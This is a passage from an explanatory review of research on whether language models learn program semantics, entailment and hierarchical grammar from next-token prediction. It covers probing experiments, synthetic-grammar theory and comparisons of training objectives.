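The probes could also predict later states to some extent. The strongest probe scored 77.3 for the state two instructions ahead. Knowing the robot's current state perfectly and assuming it would not change would score 75.6. Jin and Rinard suggest that the model encodes what it intends to write. However, the final grids are part of the text, so the probe may partly be reading out where the robot has to end up.

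To test how much the model depends on the final grids, the researchers replaced them with empty ones and fed it the original programs. The three scores for the robot's state after the instructions already written fell by only 3 to 4 points. The model therefore carries enough information to work out the robot's state without being given the final grids.

The model could still have memorised the results of common sequences. But the training programs have at least six instructions, so the training text never includes the grid after five or fewer. The strongest probe identified the robot's position correctly 74.9 per cent of the time after five instructions and 73.6 per cent after six, which is little sign of memorisation. However, the linear probe's accuracy on direction rose from 51.5 to 59.9 per cent, so the model probably recalled some results.

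### Changing what the instructions mean

The probe, not the model, might also be computing what the programs do. If the model's vectors contained only the starting grids and a list of instructions, a probe could learn to execute the instructions itself. Hewitt and Liang's random-label control would not reveal this, because random labels remove the rules that such a probe would learn.

Jin and Rinard gave the instructions new meanings. They kept the model, its vectors and the programs unchanged, worked out the robot's states under the new meanings, and trained new probes to predict them. In the "flip" version, turnLeft and turnRight swap meanings. In the "adversarial" version, turnRight moves the robot forward, move and putMarker turn it left, and turnLeft and pickMarker turn it right.

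The table follows the program "move, turnRight, move" for a robot that starts facing north with no obstacles nearby.

| After | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| move | 1 north, facing north | 1 north, facing north | at the start, facing west |
| turnRight | 1 north, facing east | 1 north, facing west | 1 west, facing west |
| move | 1 north and 1 east, facing east | 1 north and 1 west, facing west | 1 west, facing south |

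If the vectors contain only the list of instructions, a new probe should be able to learn any of the three columns about equally well. If they contain the robot's original state instead, the flip probe has to mirror it, which is simple when there are no obstacles. The adversarial probe has a harder problem, because the original state alone is not enough to determine the adversarial one. For example, the program "turnRight, move, turnLeft, move, turnRight" leads to the same original state as the program in the table but a different adversarial state, with the robot one square north and one west, facing west.

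The new probes scored lower in every case:

| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| one hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The gap between the original and flip scores was close to zero during babbling, which confirms that the high early scores came from the probes. The gap became clearly positive around the final phase. Jin and Rinard conclude that the vectors contain more than a list of instructions.

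The vectors probably contain such a list as well. For the state after the instructions already written, the strongest probe scored 85.6 with the original meanings and 82.5 with the adversarial ones. It could hardly have scored that high on the adversarial states without information about the individual instructions, so much of the 85.6 may also come from the probe computing the state from those instructions.

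In a follow-up, Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, set out when such a gap is good evidence. Let acc(A, B) be the probe's accuracy when the model trained on programs with meanings A and the probe has to predict states under meanings B. With M for the original meanings and M′ for the altered ones, the comparison is valid if

acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M) and acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M)

Roughly, the altered meanings must be at least as easy to probe as the original ones. The flip version probably comes close to this because it is nearly a mirror image of the original. The adversarial version may not, because four of its five instructions turn the robot, compared with two in the original, which makes direction harder to track. The flip gaps are therefore better evidence, but they are small, at 1.7 to 5.9 points in the table. They shrink to less than one point with empty final grids and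 the state after the instructions already written.

These tests change what the probe has to predict but do not change the model, so they do not show that the model uses the robot's state to choose its next instruction. Jin and Rinard describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues tested this kind of use by editing the internal board representation of a Transformer trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. The model's next moves fitted the edited board. A similar edit to the program model's representation of the robot's position would show whether the model relies on it.

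### Proofs about learning meaning from text

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied the unit-test question mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. Unit tests contain assertions such as "x = 3; assert x == 3", which programmers usually write only if they expect them to hold. In the proof, the learner has an ideal version of this evidence because it can query whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. From the answers, it must build a representation of each expression that a second program can use to tell which expressions are equal.

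A learner can represent expressions by their values if each expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings, from shortest to longest, and represents each expression by the first string with the same value. It would then represent both "2+2" and "4" as "4".

It can be impossible to learn what expressions mean if their values depend on context, as with variables in code or pronouns in English. The proof uses a family of languages in which programs test whether n < M, where M is a hidden number that may be infinite. If the learner checks every n up to 1,000 and the answer is always "true", M could be 1,001 or infinite. However many values the learner checks, if the answer is always "true", it can't tell whether M is finite.

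The result depends on n having no upper limit and on the learner having to be right in every context. If n cannot exceed a million, about 20 well-chosen questions are enough. A learner that ran the programs on a finite number of values would face the same doubt, so the problem is not specific to text. Merrill and colleagues expect natural language to be harder than code, but prove nothing about it.

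Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, reached a more positive result for inference. A sentence x entails y if y is true in every situation where x is true. The simplest version of the proof assumes that speakers choose at random among all the sentences they believe. Then x entails y exactly when

p(x followed by y) = p(x followed by x)

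Suppose John has either one cat or two, with equal probability, and speakers can say only "John has a cat" or "John has two cats". If he has one, they always say the first sentence, and if he has two, they say each half the time. The probability of "two cats" followed by "a cat" is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. This equals the probability of "two cats" twice, so "two cats" entails "a cat". The reverse order also has probability 0.125, but "a cat" twice has probability 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. Because these differ, "a cat" does not entail "two cats".

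A second version assumes more realistic speakers, who try to be informative and brief and gain nothing by saying what the listener can already infer. The test becomes

p(x followed by y) / p(x alone) = p(y followed by y) / p(y alone)

where "alone" means that the text ends after that sentence. The proof also assumes an ideal language model, one that reproduces the probabilities of all texts exactly. Estimating them by counting would take about 10¹⁰ training sentences for four-word sentences and 10¹⁷ for ten-word ones. A neural model could generalise from less text, but next-token training gives it little reason to estimate the probability of a repeated sentence accurately, because people rarely write one.

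Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the second test on real next-token models. The theory predicts that entailed sentences will be less probable, but they were more probable. The test detected entailment better than chance across several large collections of sentence pairs, but only with its direction reversed. People apparently repeat themselves more than the theory assumes. In samples of books, news, reviews and other texts, between 0.2 and 1.9 per cent of sentences were entailed by the five before them, whereas the theory predicts about 0.001 per cent.

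In a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters, scores on three of the collections rose sharply at about 1 billion training tokens. This sign of inference therefore appeared no later than the rise in syntactic attention that Aoyama and Wilcox found in Pythia at about 2 billion tokens. However, it may not require much understanding of meaning. Entailed sentences often share words and topics with the sentence before them, which could make them more probable, and the study's sentence-length baseline does not rule this out.

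### From programs to ordinary text

Jin and Rinard's experiment answers Bender and Koller's point about unit tests, because the model learned to use the grids through next-token prediction without any built-in ability to interpret them. It does not refute the claim about training on code alone, because the training text included the inputs and outputs that the Java example leaves out. The grids are also strings of tokens, so the model learned to connect text with other text, not with anything outside language.

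Ordinary text also constrains meaning much less than the Karel training data does. Jin and Rinard's model had 2.5 million pairs of complete grids to learn five instructions from. Each instruction always followed the same rule, and every program was correct. A sentence such as "The guard dropped the keys" rarely comes with a full description of the room before and after. Writers leave out what readers can infer, and some of what they write is false. A model might still learn a good deal by combining many incomplete descriptions, but the success with Karel gives little indication of how much.

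Developers of code models have started to add programs' intermediate states to the training text. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) argues that ordinary code gives next-token models little information about which values a variable can take or which branch of a program will run. Its developers therefore ran programs in 14 languages and recorded their intermediate states. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) reports that Code World Model, which was also trained on such records, can reliably predict the execution of Python programs line by line. But these records contain the intermediate states that Jin and Rinard withheld, so this result does not show that a model can infer the states from code alone.

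Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, tested whether 11 leading models could apply new meanings to familiar symbols. They gave the models programs in a small version of C, along with the changed rules. If "+" means subtraction, for example, "2+2" is 0. The models predicted a program's final state with up to 90 per cent accuracy under the normal rules, but accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 points when the meanings changed and the programs became more complex.

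Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that the models often rely on associations from training instead of the rules they are given. The models may still represent what "+" normally does, since a well-learned meaning could make a new one harder to apply. Jin and Rinard took lower scores under altered meanings as evidence that their model had learned the original ones.

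## A synthetic grammar whose levels are known

Jin and Rinard could compare their model's vectors with the robot's true state because they had generated the programs themselves. Synthetic grammars offer the same advantage for sentence structure. Because researchers write the rules, they know the correct tree for each sentence and can calculate in advance how much text a learner needs to discover each level of that tree. In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) made this calculation for a simple form of next-token prediction and tested it on trained networks.

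### The random hierarchy model

Their grammar is the random hierarchy model, which Cagnetta and others first used to study classification. It has L levels of hidden symbols above the tokens, with v different symbols at each level. Each symbol has m possible expansions, each a string of s symbols from the level below. The rules are random, except that two different symbols can never produce the same string. To generate a sentence, one picks a top-level symbol at random and keeps replacing symbols with randomly chosen expansions until only tokens are left. Every sentence has s^L tokens, and all sentences the grammar allows are equally probable.

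The following invented grammar has two levels, with four symbols per level (v = 4). Each symbol has two possible expansions (m = 2), and each expansion is a pair of symbols (s = 2).

| Level-2 symbol | Expansions | Level-1 symbol | Expansions |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | AB or CC | A | ab or cd |
| Q | BC or DD | B | ba or dd |
| R | CD or AA | C | ac or bb |
| S | DA or BB | D | ca or db |

For example, R can become AA, and the two As can become "ab" and "cd", which gives the sentence "abcd". The grammar allows 32 of the 256 possible strings of four tokens.

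The network has to predict the last token of each sentence from all the others. Suppose it receives "abc". If it uses only the "c", the final pair could be "cd" or "ca", so "d" and "a" are equally likely. But "ab" can only come from A, and the symbol after A is always A or B. Of these, only A can expand to a pair that begins with "c", so the last token must be "d".

### Why deeper levels need more data

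The symbol A never appears in the training data, but the data contain evidence of it. After "ab" or "cd", which are both expansions of A, the last token is "d" half the time and "a" or "b" a quarter of the time each. After "ac" or "bb", the two expansions of C, it is "b" half the time and "a" or "c" a quarter of the time each. A learner could therefore group pairs that give the same probabilities for the last token and treat each group as one symbol. In a deeper grammar, it could then group pairs of these new symbols in the same way and continue up the tree.

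To form the groups, the learner must be able to detect these dependencies in its training data. Cagnetta and Wyart measure the dependency between a token x at one position and a token y at the end of the sentence as

C(x, y) = p(x and y) − p(x) p(y)

and take the root mean square over all pairs of tokens. In the small grammar this is 0.059 for the last two tokens, which come from the same level-1 symbol. For the last token and either of the first two, which share only a level-2 symbol, it is 0.016. In general, when v and m are large, the dependency becomes m times weaker with each additional level between two tokens and their common ancestor.

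A finite training set also contains chance correlations. With P training sentences, this sampling noise has a typical size of 1/√(v²P), so the learner can detect only dependencies stronger than that. Setting the two quantities equal gives the number of sentences needed to detect dependencies at level ℓ:

P_ℓ = v × m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − m/v^(s−1))

One grammar in the experiments had three levels, with v = 32 and m = 8, and each symbol expanded into a pair. The table applies the paper's formulas to this grammar. The last column gives an upper bound on the loss, the natural logarithm of the average number of tokens that remain possible.

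| Deepest level detected | Preceding tokens used | Training sentences needed | Last tokens still possible, on average | Bound on loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | – | 32 | 3.47 |
| 1 | 1 | 341 | 8.7 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 3 | 21,845 | 3.1 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.4 million | 1.7 | 0.54 |

Each further level takes m², or 64, times as much data. This is still far less than an n-gram model would need, because a model that only counts sequences would have to be trained on all of the grammar's roughly 67 million different eight-token sentences.

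The formulas also connect sudden and gradual improvement. Each new level lowers the loss in a step, but over many levels the steps approximate a smooth curve in which the reducible part of the loss falls as P^(−α), with

α = log(v^(s−1)/m) / (2 log m)

For the grammar in the table α is 1/3, so eight times as much data would halve the reducible loss.

### What the trained networks did

Cagnetta and Wyart trained three-layer Transformers on training sets of different sizes. As the training set grew, the loss fell in steps, at roughly the predicted set sizes and to roughly the predicted values. When they shortened the context to one or three tokens, the loss stopped falling after the first or second step, respectively, as expected if the later steps come from using more distant tokens.

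Cagnetta and Wyart also trained convolutional networks, in which each layer combines a few neighbouring positions. The first two thresholds grew with m as predicted, but the third step needed less data than the formula predicts. They suggest this is because a convolutional network uses the same weights at every position, so what it learns about one pair of tokens applies to all the others. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) develops the theory further and compares the two kinds of network on the same last-token task.

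To examine the model's internal states, Cagnetta and Wyart changed the input sentences in two ways. One change kept a hidden symbol but chose a new expansion for it, as when A produces "cd" instead of "ab". The other replaced the hidden symbol. A layer that represents only the symbol should respond to the second change but not to the first. With little training data, the internal states responded about equally to both. When the amount of data was near the predicted threshold for each level, the higher layers' response to the first change became almost negligible compared with their response to the second.

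This is direct evidence that the networks came to represent the hidden symbols, and that higher levels required more data. However, the test used only convolutional networks whose layers combined exactly s positions at a time, in the same arrangement as the tree, so unlike a Transformer, they did not have to discover which tokens belong together. Cagnetta and Wyart also have no proof that gradient descent follows the grouping strategy.

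These experiments also order the levels by the amount of data needed to learn them, not by when they are learned during training. Each point on the loss curves is a separate network, trained until it fitted its own training set. The theory predicts which levels a network can learn from a given amount of data, but not which it learns first when it has enough data for all of them. When a model trains on new text at every step, data and training time increase together, so the thresholds may also predict the order in which it learns the levels. Saphra and Lopez had earlier found such a sequence in LSTMs, which learned short-range dependencies first and then used them to build longer ones.

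### Shakespeare and Wikipedia

Real text has no known set of hidden symbols, but its correlations also weaken with distance. Cagnetta and Wyart therefore tested the more general prediction that the amount of training data limits how much of the context a model can use. They split Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles into characters and trained Transformers with BERT's design to predict the last character of a passage from those before it.

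For each context length t, the loss fell with more data and then levelled off. The amount of data at which it levelled off grew as t^z, where z is twice the exponent with which correlations decay. The estimated z was about 2.8 for Shakespeare and 3.1 for Wikipedia, so using twice as much context takes about seven to nine times as much data. Rescaling the loss curves with these values made the curves for different context lengths coincide.

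The result supports the link between the amount of training data and usable context, and it fits the progression from unigrams to 5-grams that Michaelov and colleagues found during training. It is not evidence that the models learned phrases before clauses, because Cagnetta and Wyart did not look for linguistic structure in the models' internal states. A model that learned only longer and longer character sequences could also use more context as its training set grew.

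### Trees hundreds of tokens long

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied much harder grammars and followed what one model learned over time. They wrote seven grammars, each with seven levels, counting the root and the tokens. A symbol expands into two or three symbols, so sentences vary in length, up to 729 tokens. The five harder grammars have only three symbols at each level below the root. The same short string can therefore come from several different symbols, and the model may need distant tokens to tell which is correct.

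Allen-Zhu and Li trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on next-token prediction, using 4.9 billion tokens of newly generated sentences. The models completed sentences correctly most of the time. To find out whether the models represented the trees, they trained a linear probe on the last layer to predict each token's ancestor at every level. The probe combined the vectors from all positions in the text, because the start of a phrase often isn't enough to identify what kind of phrase it is.

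The table gives the probe's accuracy, in per cent, on the hardest grammar for a model with GPT-2's original design.

| Level of the ancestor | Untrained network | Step 2,500 | Step 25,000 | Step 50,000 | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| just above the tokens | 71.3 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| two above | 49.9 | 84.2 | 97.2 | 97.5 | 97.6 |
| three above | 44.6 | 57.2 | 90.6 | 93.3 | 94.3 |
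| four above | 59.1 | 59.9 | 76.3 | 84.4 | 88.4 |
| just below the root | 68.6 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 80.5 | 85.9 |

At step 2,500, the probe found the lowest ancestors almost perfectly, but at the two highest levels it did no better than on an untrained network. Here the model learned the levels in order, from the tokens upwards, with some overlap, since the middle levels kept improving while it was learning the higher ones. Raw accuracy alone would suggest a different order, because at step 2,500 it was higher just below the root than three levels above the tokens, although the model had learned something only about the lower of these two levels.

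Newer ways of encoding word positions helped, and with one of them the finished model reached 93.5 per cent just below the root. On the easiest grammar, the probe scored 100 per cent at every level.

Allen-Zhu and Li also trained DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, with masked language modelling. On the hardest grammar it scored slightly higher than the GPT-2 design at two of the lower levels, but it scored only 77.5 per cent at the level just below the root. They suggest that a masked model can usually fill in a missing token from its close surroundings, so the top of the tree is less useful to it. They ran each experiment only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

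The models' attention also followed the trees. The last token of a phrase tended to attend to the last tokens of neighbouring phrases. Standard parsing algorithms need links of this kind because they combine the results for short stretches of text into results for longer ones. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the models work in a similar way, but they did not remove the links to test whether the models depend on them.

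In a further experiment, they replaced each token with a random word from a set, much as a grammar rule might specify "a noun" without specifying which one. The trained model's initial word vectors clustered by set. Next-token prediction can therefore produce something like parts of speech even when the words have no meaning.

### How close the grammars are to language

The random hierarchy model gives every sentence the same tree, so a learner never has to work out where a phrase begins or ends. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) removed this restriction in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*. In their grammar, a symbol can expand into either two or three others, which also makes short strings ambiguous. They compare this with English sentences that begin "The complex houses", where "houses" can be a noun or a verb.

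They showed that a learner can still recover the rules by grouping pairs and triples of symbols according to their correlations, because the rest of the sentence resolves the local ambiguities. Convolutional networks and Transformers needed the predicted amount of data. But these networks were trained on labeled examples to predict the symbol at the root of each sentence. A next-token model gets no such labels, so the result does not show that it would learn these grammars with the same amount of data.

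The grammar also simplifies language by making all expansions equally common, whereas a few constructions account for much of ordinary language. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes an extension in which rule frequencies at one level follow a power law, with a few common rules and many rare ones. With unequal frequencies, a model could learn a common rule high in the tree before a rare one near the tokens.

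Parley and colleagues point out that rules designed to remove the relevant correlations make learning practically impossible for long inputs. The theory therefore describes what is learnable in typical grammars with randomly chosen rules, and it applies to English only to the extent that English has similar correlations. English grammar may be easier to learn in some respects. Allen-Zhu and Li report that a model with about 100,000 parameters can learn a grammar derived from annotated English sentences, which are shorter and less ambiguous than those of their own grammars.

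Depth and distance are also more closely connected in the random hierarchy model than in English. The network predicts the last token, and tokens whose common ancestor with it is higher in the tree are always further away. In the English sentence "Dogs bark", the subject and verb join at the top of the tree but are next to each other. By the theory's reasoning, a model should learn this relation early if the two words are strongly correlated, even though they join high in the tree. Bottom-up learning in a synthetic grammar is therefore weak evidence that models learn English phrases before clauses.

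The sentences of these grammars also do not refer to anything. Parley and colleagues note that hidden symbols could stand for abstract aspects of meaning as well as syntax, but the mathematics does not distinguish the two. The theory predicts that levels near the tokens take less data to learn than levels near the root, but not whether syntax is learned before semantics. If its reasoning about correlations carries over to real text, the order would depend on how strongly each property affects which words occur together.

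## Changing the training objective

A masked model could also learn from the correlations in the synthetic grammars, so the order of learning need not come from next-token prediction itself. Researchers can test what the objective contributes by training similar models with different objectives. Chen and colleagues added a penalty on syntactic attention to BERT's loss but kept the masked-word task. Other studies replace the task or mix new ones into the training text.

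### What the next-token loss rewards

The loss is an average over all tokens. The benefit of learning a pattern therefore depends on how often the pattern matters and how much it improves the prediction when it does:

saving per token = share of tokens affected × average of log₂(new probability / old probability)

The following table uses illustrative numbers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model that gives every token the same probability has a loss of 15.6 bits per token. If predicting from word frequencies gives a loss of 10.6 bits, learning those frequencies reduces the loss by 5 bits per token.

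| What the model learns | Tokens affected | Probability of the right word | Bits saved on those tokens | Bits saved per token overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word frequencies | all | varies | 5 | 5 |
| verb agreement | 1 in 50 | from 0.5 to 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| agreement despite a misleading noun | 1 in 500 | from 0.2 to 0.95 | 2.25 | 0.0045 |

The last row describes a model that already matches verbs to the nearest noun. This shortcut usually works, so the full rule saves only another 0.0045 bits per token, about a thousandth of the saving from word frequencies.

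Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss, so word frequencies dominate the early updates. Once the model has learned them, rarer patterns make up more of the remaining loss. Models should therefore learn rare patterns late. This prediction is rough, because some patterns are harder to represent than others and one change in the weights can help with several patterns at once.

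A pattern that lowers the average loss only slightly takes longer to learn, but the small reduction does not limit how well the model can eventually learn it. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the text everywhere, including after rare constructions. In the roughly 300 billion tokens of Pythia's training, a pattern that affects one token in 500 comes up 600 million times. A model may still miss the pattern because it is too small or stops training too soon, but learning it would always lower the loss. The argument that form cannot teach meaning raises the separate problem that some information may be missing from the text altogether.

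Masked language modelling favours frequent patterns for the same reason, so the calculation does not show what is special about next-token prediction.

### Not learned, learned late or not expressed

A model that fails a test for a property may never learn it, may learn it later in training, or may already have learned it without showing it in its output. Testing later checkpoints can reveal late learning, and probes and interventions can reveal knowledge missing from the output. It is harder to establish that an objective cannot teach a property at all, because a negative result may only mean that the training was too short or the test unsuitable.

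### Training data that fit two rules

In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained small Transformers on examples that fit two different rules. In one task, the model turns statements into questions, such as "My dog does chase the cats that do sleep" into "Does my dog chase the cats that do sleep?" A model can get this right by moving the auxiliary of the main clause, which is a rule about structure, or by moving the first auxiliary in the sentence, which is a rule about word order.

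The rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't bark does sleep". The structural rule produces "Does my dog who doesn't bark sleep?", while the word-order rule produces "Doesn't my dog who bark does sleep?" The training data include statements of this kind for the model to copy, but never the matching questions. In the test, the model must choose the first word of such questions. A model that follows the structural rule scores 100 per cent, and one that follows the word-order rule scores 0.

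Four other tasks follow the same plan and cover German questions, passives, changing past tense to present, and choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. Most of the models had 18 million parameters and trained from random weights, with five runs for each objective and task.

| Objective | What the model learns to predict | Result on sentences that separate the rules |
|---|---|---|
| next-token prediction | every token of the input and the output | high accuracy on all five tasks |
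| sequence-to-sequence | the output, after a separate network reads the input | high only when changing tense |
| prefix language modelling | the output, with a single network | high on passives, much lower elsewhere |
| classification | a single label, such as the auxiliary to move | no run reached 100 per cent on any task |
| fill in the blank | auxiliaries or verbs at chosen positions | no run reached 100 per cent on any task |

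Next-token models averaged about 75 per cent on English questions and on tense. Some runs reached 100 per cent on every task, while others did much worse. When Ahuja and colleagues varied the size and shape of the networks, no other objective matched next-token prediction on English questions. Prefix language modelling came closest, at 60 per cent with 12 layers, and in some settings it matched next-token prediction on German questions and passives. A recurrent network also followed the structural rule on English questions when trained on next-token prediction, but not when trained sequence-to-sequence.

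In this experiment, prefix language modelling differs from next-token prediction only in leaving the input sentence out of the loss. The input sentence may therefore provide the evidence for structure. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), whose question data Ahuja and colleagues reused, point out in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* that their sentences contain indirect cues to structure. For example, in "my walrus by the yaks does read", "does" agrees with "walrus", not the nearer "yaks". Their recurrent sequence-to-sequence networks did not learn enough from such cues. A next-token model has to predict "does" when it reads the input, so learning the structure lowers its loss, whereas a sequence-to-sequence model only has to copy the word.

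Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, had reached the opposite conclusion about Transformers. Their models almost never chose the right first word for the new questions, and favoured rules based on word order even more strongly than comparable recurrent networks did. Ahuja and colleagues think the conflict probably arose because these were sequence-to-sequence models. Petty and Frank also stopped training early, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because Ahuja and colleagues' sequence-to-sequence models still mostly failed after 300,000 training steps. These results are the clearest case of an objective failing to teach a structural rule, though only for small models trained on ambiguous data.

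These models had no earlier training on ordinary text. *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) summarises evidence that pretraining can give models a preference for structural rules. It reports that one study found models acquired this preference more easily when they were first trained on simpler language, such as speech to children.

The experiment also provides little evidence about BERT's objective, because the fill-in-the-blank models had to predict words only at positions relevant to the task, whereas BERT's training hides random tokens. When Ahuja and colleagues hid random tokens too, the models did poorly even on ordinary test sentences.

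### Both rules in the same network

The next-token models learned the structural rule late, answering familiar types of question almost perfectly long before they did well on the new ones. To find out what the models had learned in the meantime, Ahuja and colleagues searched for attention heads to switch off, without changing any other weights. They used 100 of the new questions to find heads whose removal would leave a network that followed the structural rule, and ran a second search for a network that followed word order.

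At about step 9,000, the full model chose the right first word for only 5 per cent of the new questions, but for 100 per cent with the selected heads switched off. A network that followed word order had become available at around step 6,000, and both it and the network that followed the structural rule remained available for most of training. The model could therefore apply the structural rule well before its output showed this.

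The search used examples of the correct answers, so it might have created the rule rather than found it. Two checks make this unlikely. The search failed on networks with random weights, and it found no structural subnetwork in models that had trained on additional examples fitting only the word-order rule. However, it also failed on models with one head per layer, even though these averaged about 70 per cent on the new questions. Failing to find such a subnetwork is therefore not evidence that a model lacks the rule.

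To explain the preference for structure, Ahuja and colleagues compared grammars for the agreement task. A good grammar should be simple and should also make the training sentences probable. They combined the two requirements as

log posterior = log prior + log likelihood + constant

Grammars with fewer symbols and rules have a higher prior, and grammars that fit the data better have a higher likelihood. The comparison used sequences of word categories, such as "determiner, singular noun, verb". The table leaves out the constant, which is the same for every grammar.

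| Grammar | Log prior, 120 sentence types | Log likelihood, 120 types | Sum, 120 types | Sum, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| structural rule | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| word-order rule | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| list of sentence types | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| any category after any other | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

With 120 types of sentence, the structural grammar has the highest total because it covers them with fewer rules than the word-order grammar. A Transformer trained on these sentences nearly always chose the verb that fits the structural rule. With only 12 types, the grammar that allows any sequence has the highest total, and the Transformer showed no preference between structure and word order. Both training sets contained 50,000 sentences, so the difference came from the number of sentence types.

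Two datasets are not much evidence for a link between a grammar's simplicity and what a network learns. But the second result shows that next-token prediction alone is not enough to make a model follow structure.

### Arbitrary objectives on ordinary text

The choice of objective seemed to matter much less in Alajrami and Aletras (2022), *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*. They trained BERT models on Wikipedia and books with five objectives, none of which was next-token prediction. They considered two of these linguistically motivated: predicting hidden words, and detecting words that had been moved or replaced. The other three also used hidden words, but the model had to predict something that people would find hard or meaningless to predict: the word's first character, the remainder when the sum of its characters' numerical codes is divided by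 five, or a label from 0 to 4 chosen at random.

Alajrami and Aletras then trained probes for nine properties. The table shows accuracy on four of them for the largest models, along with the average score after fine-tuning on GLUE. In the odd-word test, the probe predicts whether a noun or verb has been replaced with another.

| Objective | Main phrases | Swapped neighbours | Subject number | Odd word | GLUE |
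|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hidden word | 76.9 | 86.5 | 87.4 | 61.7 | 79.8 |
| moved or replaced words | 83.6 | 91.3 | 88.7 | 59.6 | 79.8 |
| first character | 81.1 | 85.0 | 88.9 | 56.5 | 76.7 |
| character codes | 81.4 | 82.7 | 89.1 | 54.0 | 75.2 |
| random label | 71.4 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 50.4 | 56.4 |

The model trained to predict character codes scored higher on the tests for main phrases and subject number than the model trained to predict the hidden word. Alajrami and Aletras suggest that the training text and the size of the model may matter more than the objective. But their character tasks still reward learning which words fit the context, because the hidden word determines its first character and the sum of its character codes. The model trained on random labels, which don't reward this learning, scored lowest on all the tests in the table.

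The probes are also a weak test of what the models learned from each objective, because they had a hidden layer and could learn a good deal themselves. Among the medium-sized models, the probe for verb tense scored 86.1 per cent on the model trained to predict random labels and 85.9 per cent on the one trained to predict hidden words. The objective probably mattered more than such scores suggest. On the odd-word test, where guessing gives 50 per cent, the model trained to predict hidden words scored almost 8 points higher than the one trained to predict character codes.

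These results are compatible with the strong effect of the objective in Ahuja and colleagues' experiment. Ordinary text contains sentences that distinguish a rule based on structure from one based on word order, so a model can learn the right rule from examples. Ahuja and colleagues removed those sentences, so the rule a model learned depended more on its objective.

### Adding language tasks to next-token training

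Another approach keeps next-token prediction but changes what the model reads. In *Enhancing Linguistic Competence of Language Models through Pre-training with Language Learning Tasks*, Yamaguchi, Mi and Aletras (2026) turned ordinary text into 14 kinds of exercise, such as correcting typing errors, putting shuffled words or sentences back in order and filling in missing passages. Each exercise consists of an altered text followed by the answer, and the loss covers every token of both.

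They trained models with 500 million and 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. When text was plentiful, the baseline model was trained only on ordinary text, while the other was trained on 36 billion tokens of ordinary text and 64 billion tokens of exercises. When text was limited, both models used the same 42 billion tokens of source text. The baseline was trained on that text repeatedly, while the other model was trained on it along with exercises made from it.

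The table compares the baseline with the model that also trained on exercises. "Islands" are phrases that a question word cannot move out of in English, which is why "What did you meet the man who bought?" is ungrammatical. The last column gives the average change on 11 tests of reading, common sense and word prediction.

| Parameters and text | BLiMP overall | BLiMP islands | Other tests, change in points |
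|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million, plentiful | 78.6 → 80.2 | 63.0 → 70.8 | −0.87 |
| 500 million, limited | 78.1 → 80.9 | 60.6 → 68.1 | +0.15 |
| 1 billion, plentiful | 79.0 → 80.8 | 60.2 → 71.5 | −0.07 |
| 1 billion, limited | 78.9 → 81.2 | 61.7 → 68.6 | −1.38 |

The exercises improved grammar overall, but scores for determiner-noun agreement and ellipsis fell slightly in all four comparisons. The exercises also did little to improve performance on sentences in which a question word is far from its usual position.

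In the average for the larger model with plentiful text, a gain of 5 points on COPA, a test of cause and effect, offset losses on six other tests. Scores for predicting the last word of a passage fell in all four comparisons. With limited text, the larger model also lost 4.2 points on ARC, a set of science questions. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that repeated reading of ordinary text reinforces facts, and that the exercises leave less time for this.

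Nine of the 14 exercises improved on the baseline when used alone, but some were harmful. A model trained only to put spaces back between words scored up to 33 points below the baseline on BLiMP's tests of word forms.

One reason the mixture may help is the way the loss is calculated. In ordinary text, a rule about word order may affect only a few predictions. When a model has to restore a shuffled sentence, the input already contains the words and the main task is to put them in order, so the rule affects a larger share of the tokens in the answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not measure this.

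The exercises made learning faster. After 5 billion tokens, the smaller model with exercises was already 3.3 points ahead on syntax and 6.5 points ahead on the tests that BLiMP classifies as semantics. Accuracy levelled off at around 50 billion tokens, and the baseline had not caught up by 100 billion, so the exercises did more than speed up learning. Some of the baseline's errors on islands may therefore reflect something that models of this size do not learn from ordinary text, though larger models or longer training might close the gap.

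### Grammatical sentences and probable sentences

Even a perfect next-token model would not rank all grammatical sentences above all ungrammatical ones. "The price of the tickets are too high" contains a common mistake, but people are more likely to write it than "The walrus audited the cathedral's invoices". The objective trains the model to estimate the probability of text, which depends on topic, wording and plausibility as well as grammar. Researchers can hold most of these other factors constant by comparing minimal pairs, but not by comparing unrelated sentences.

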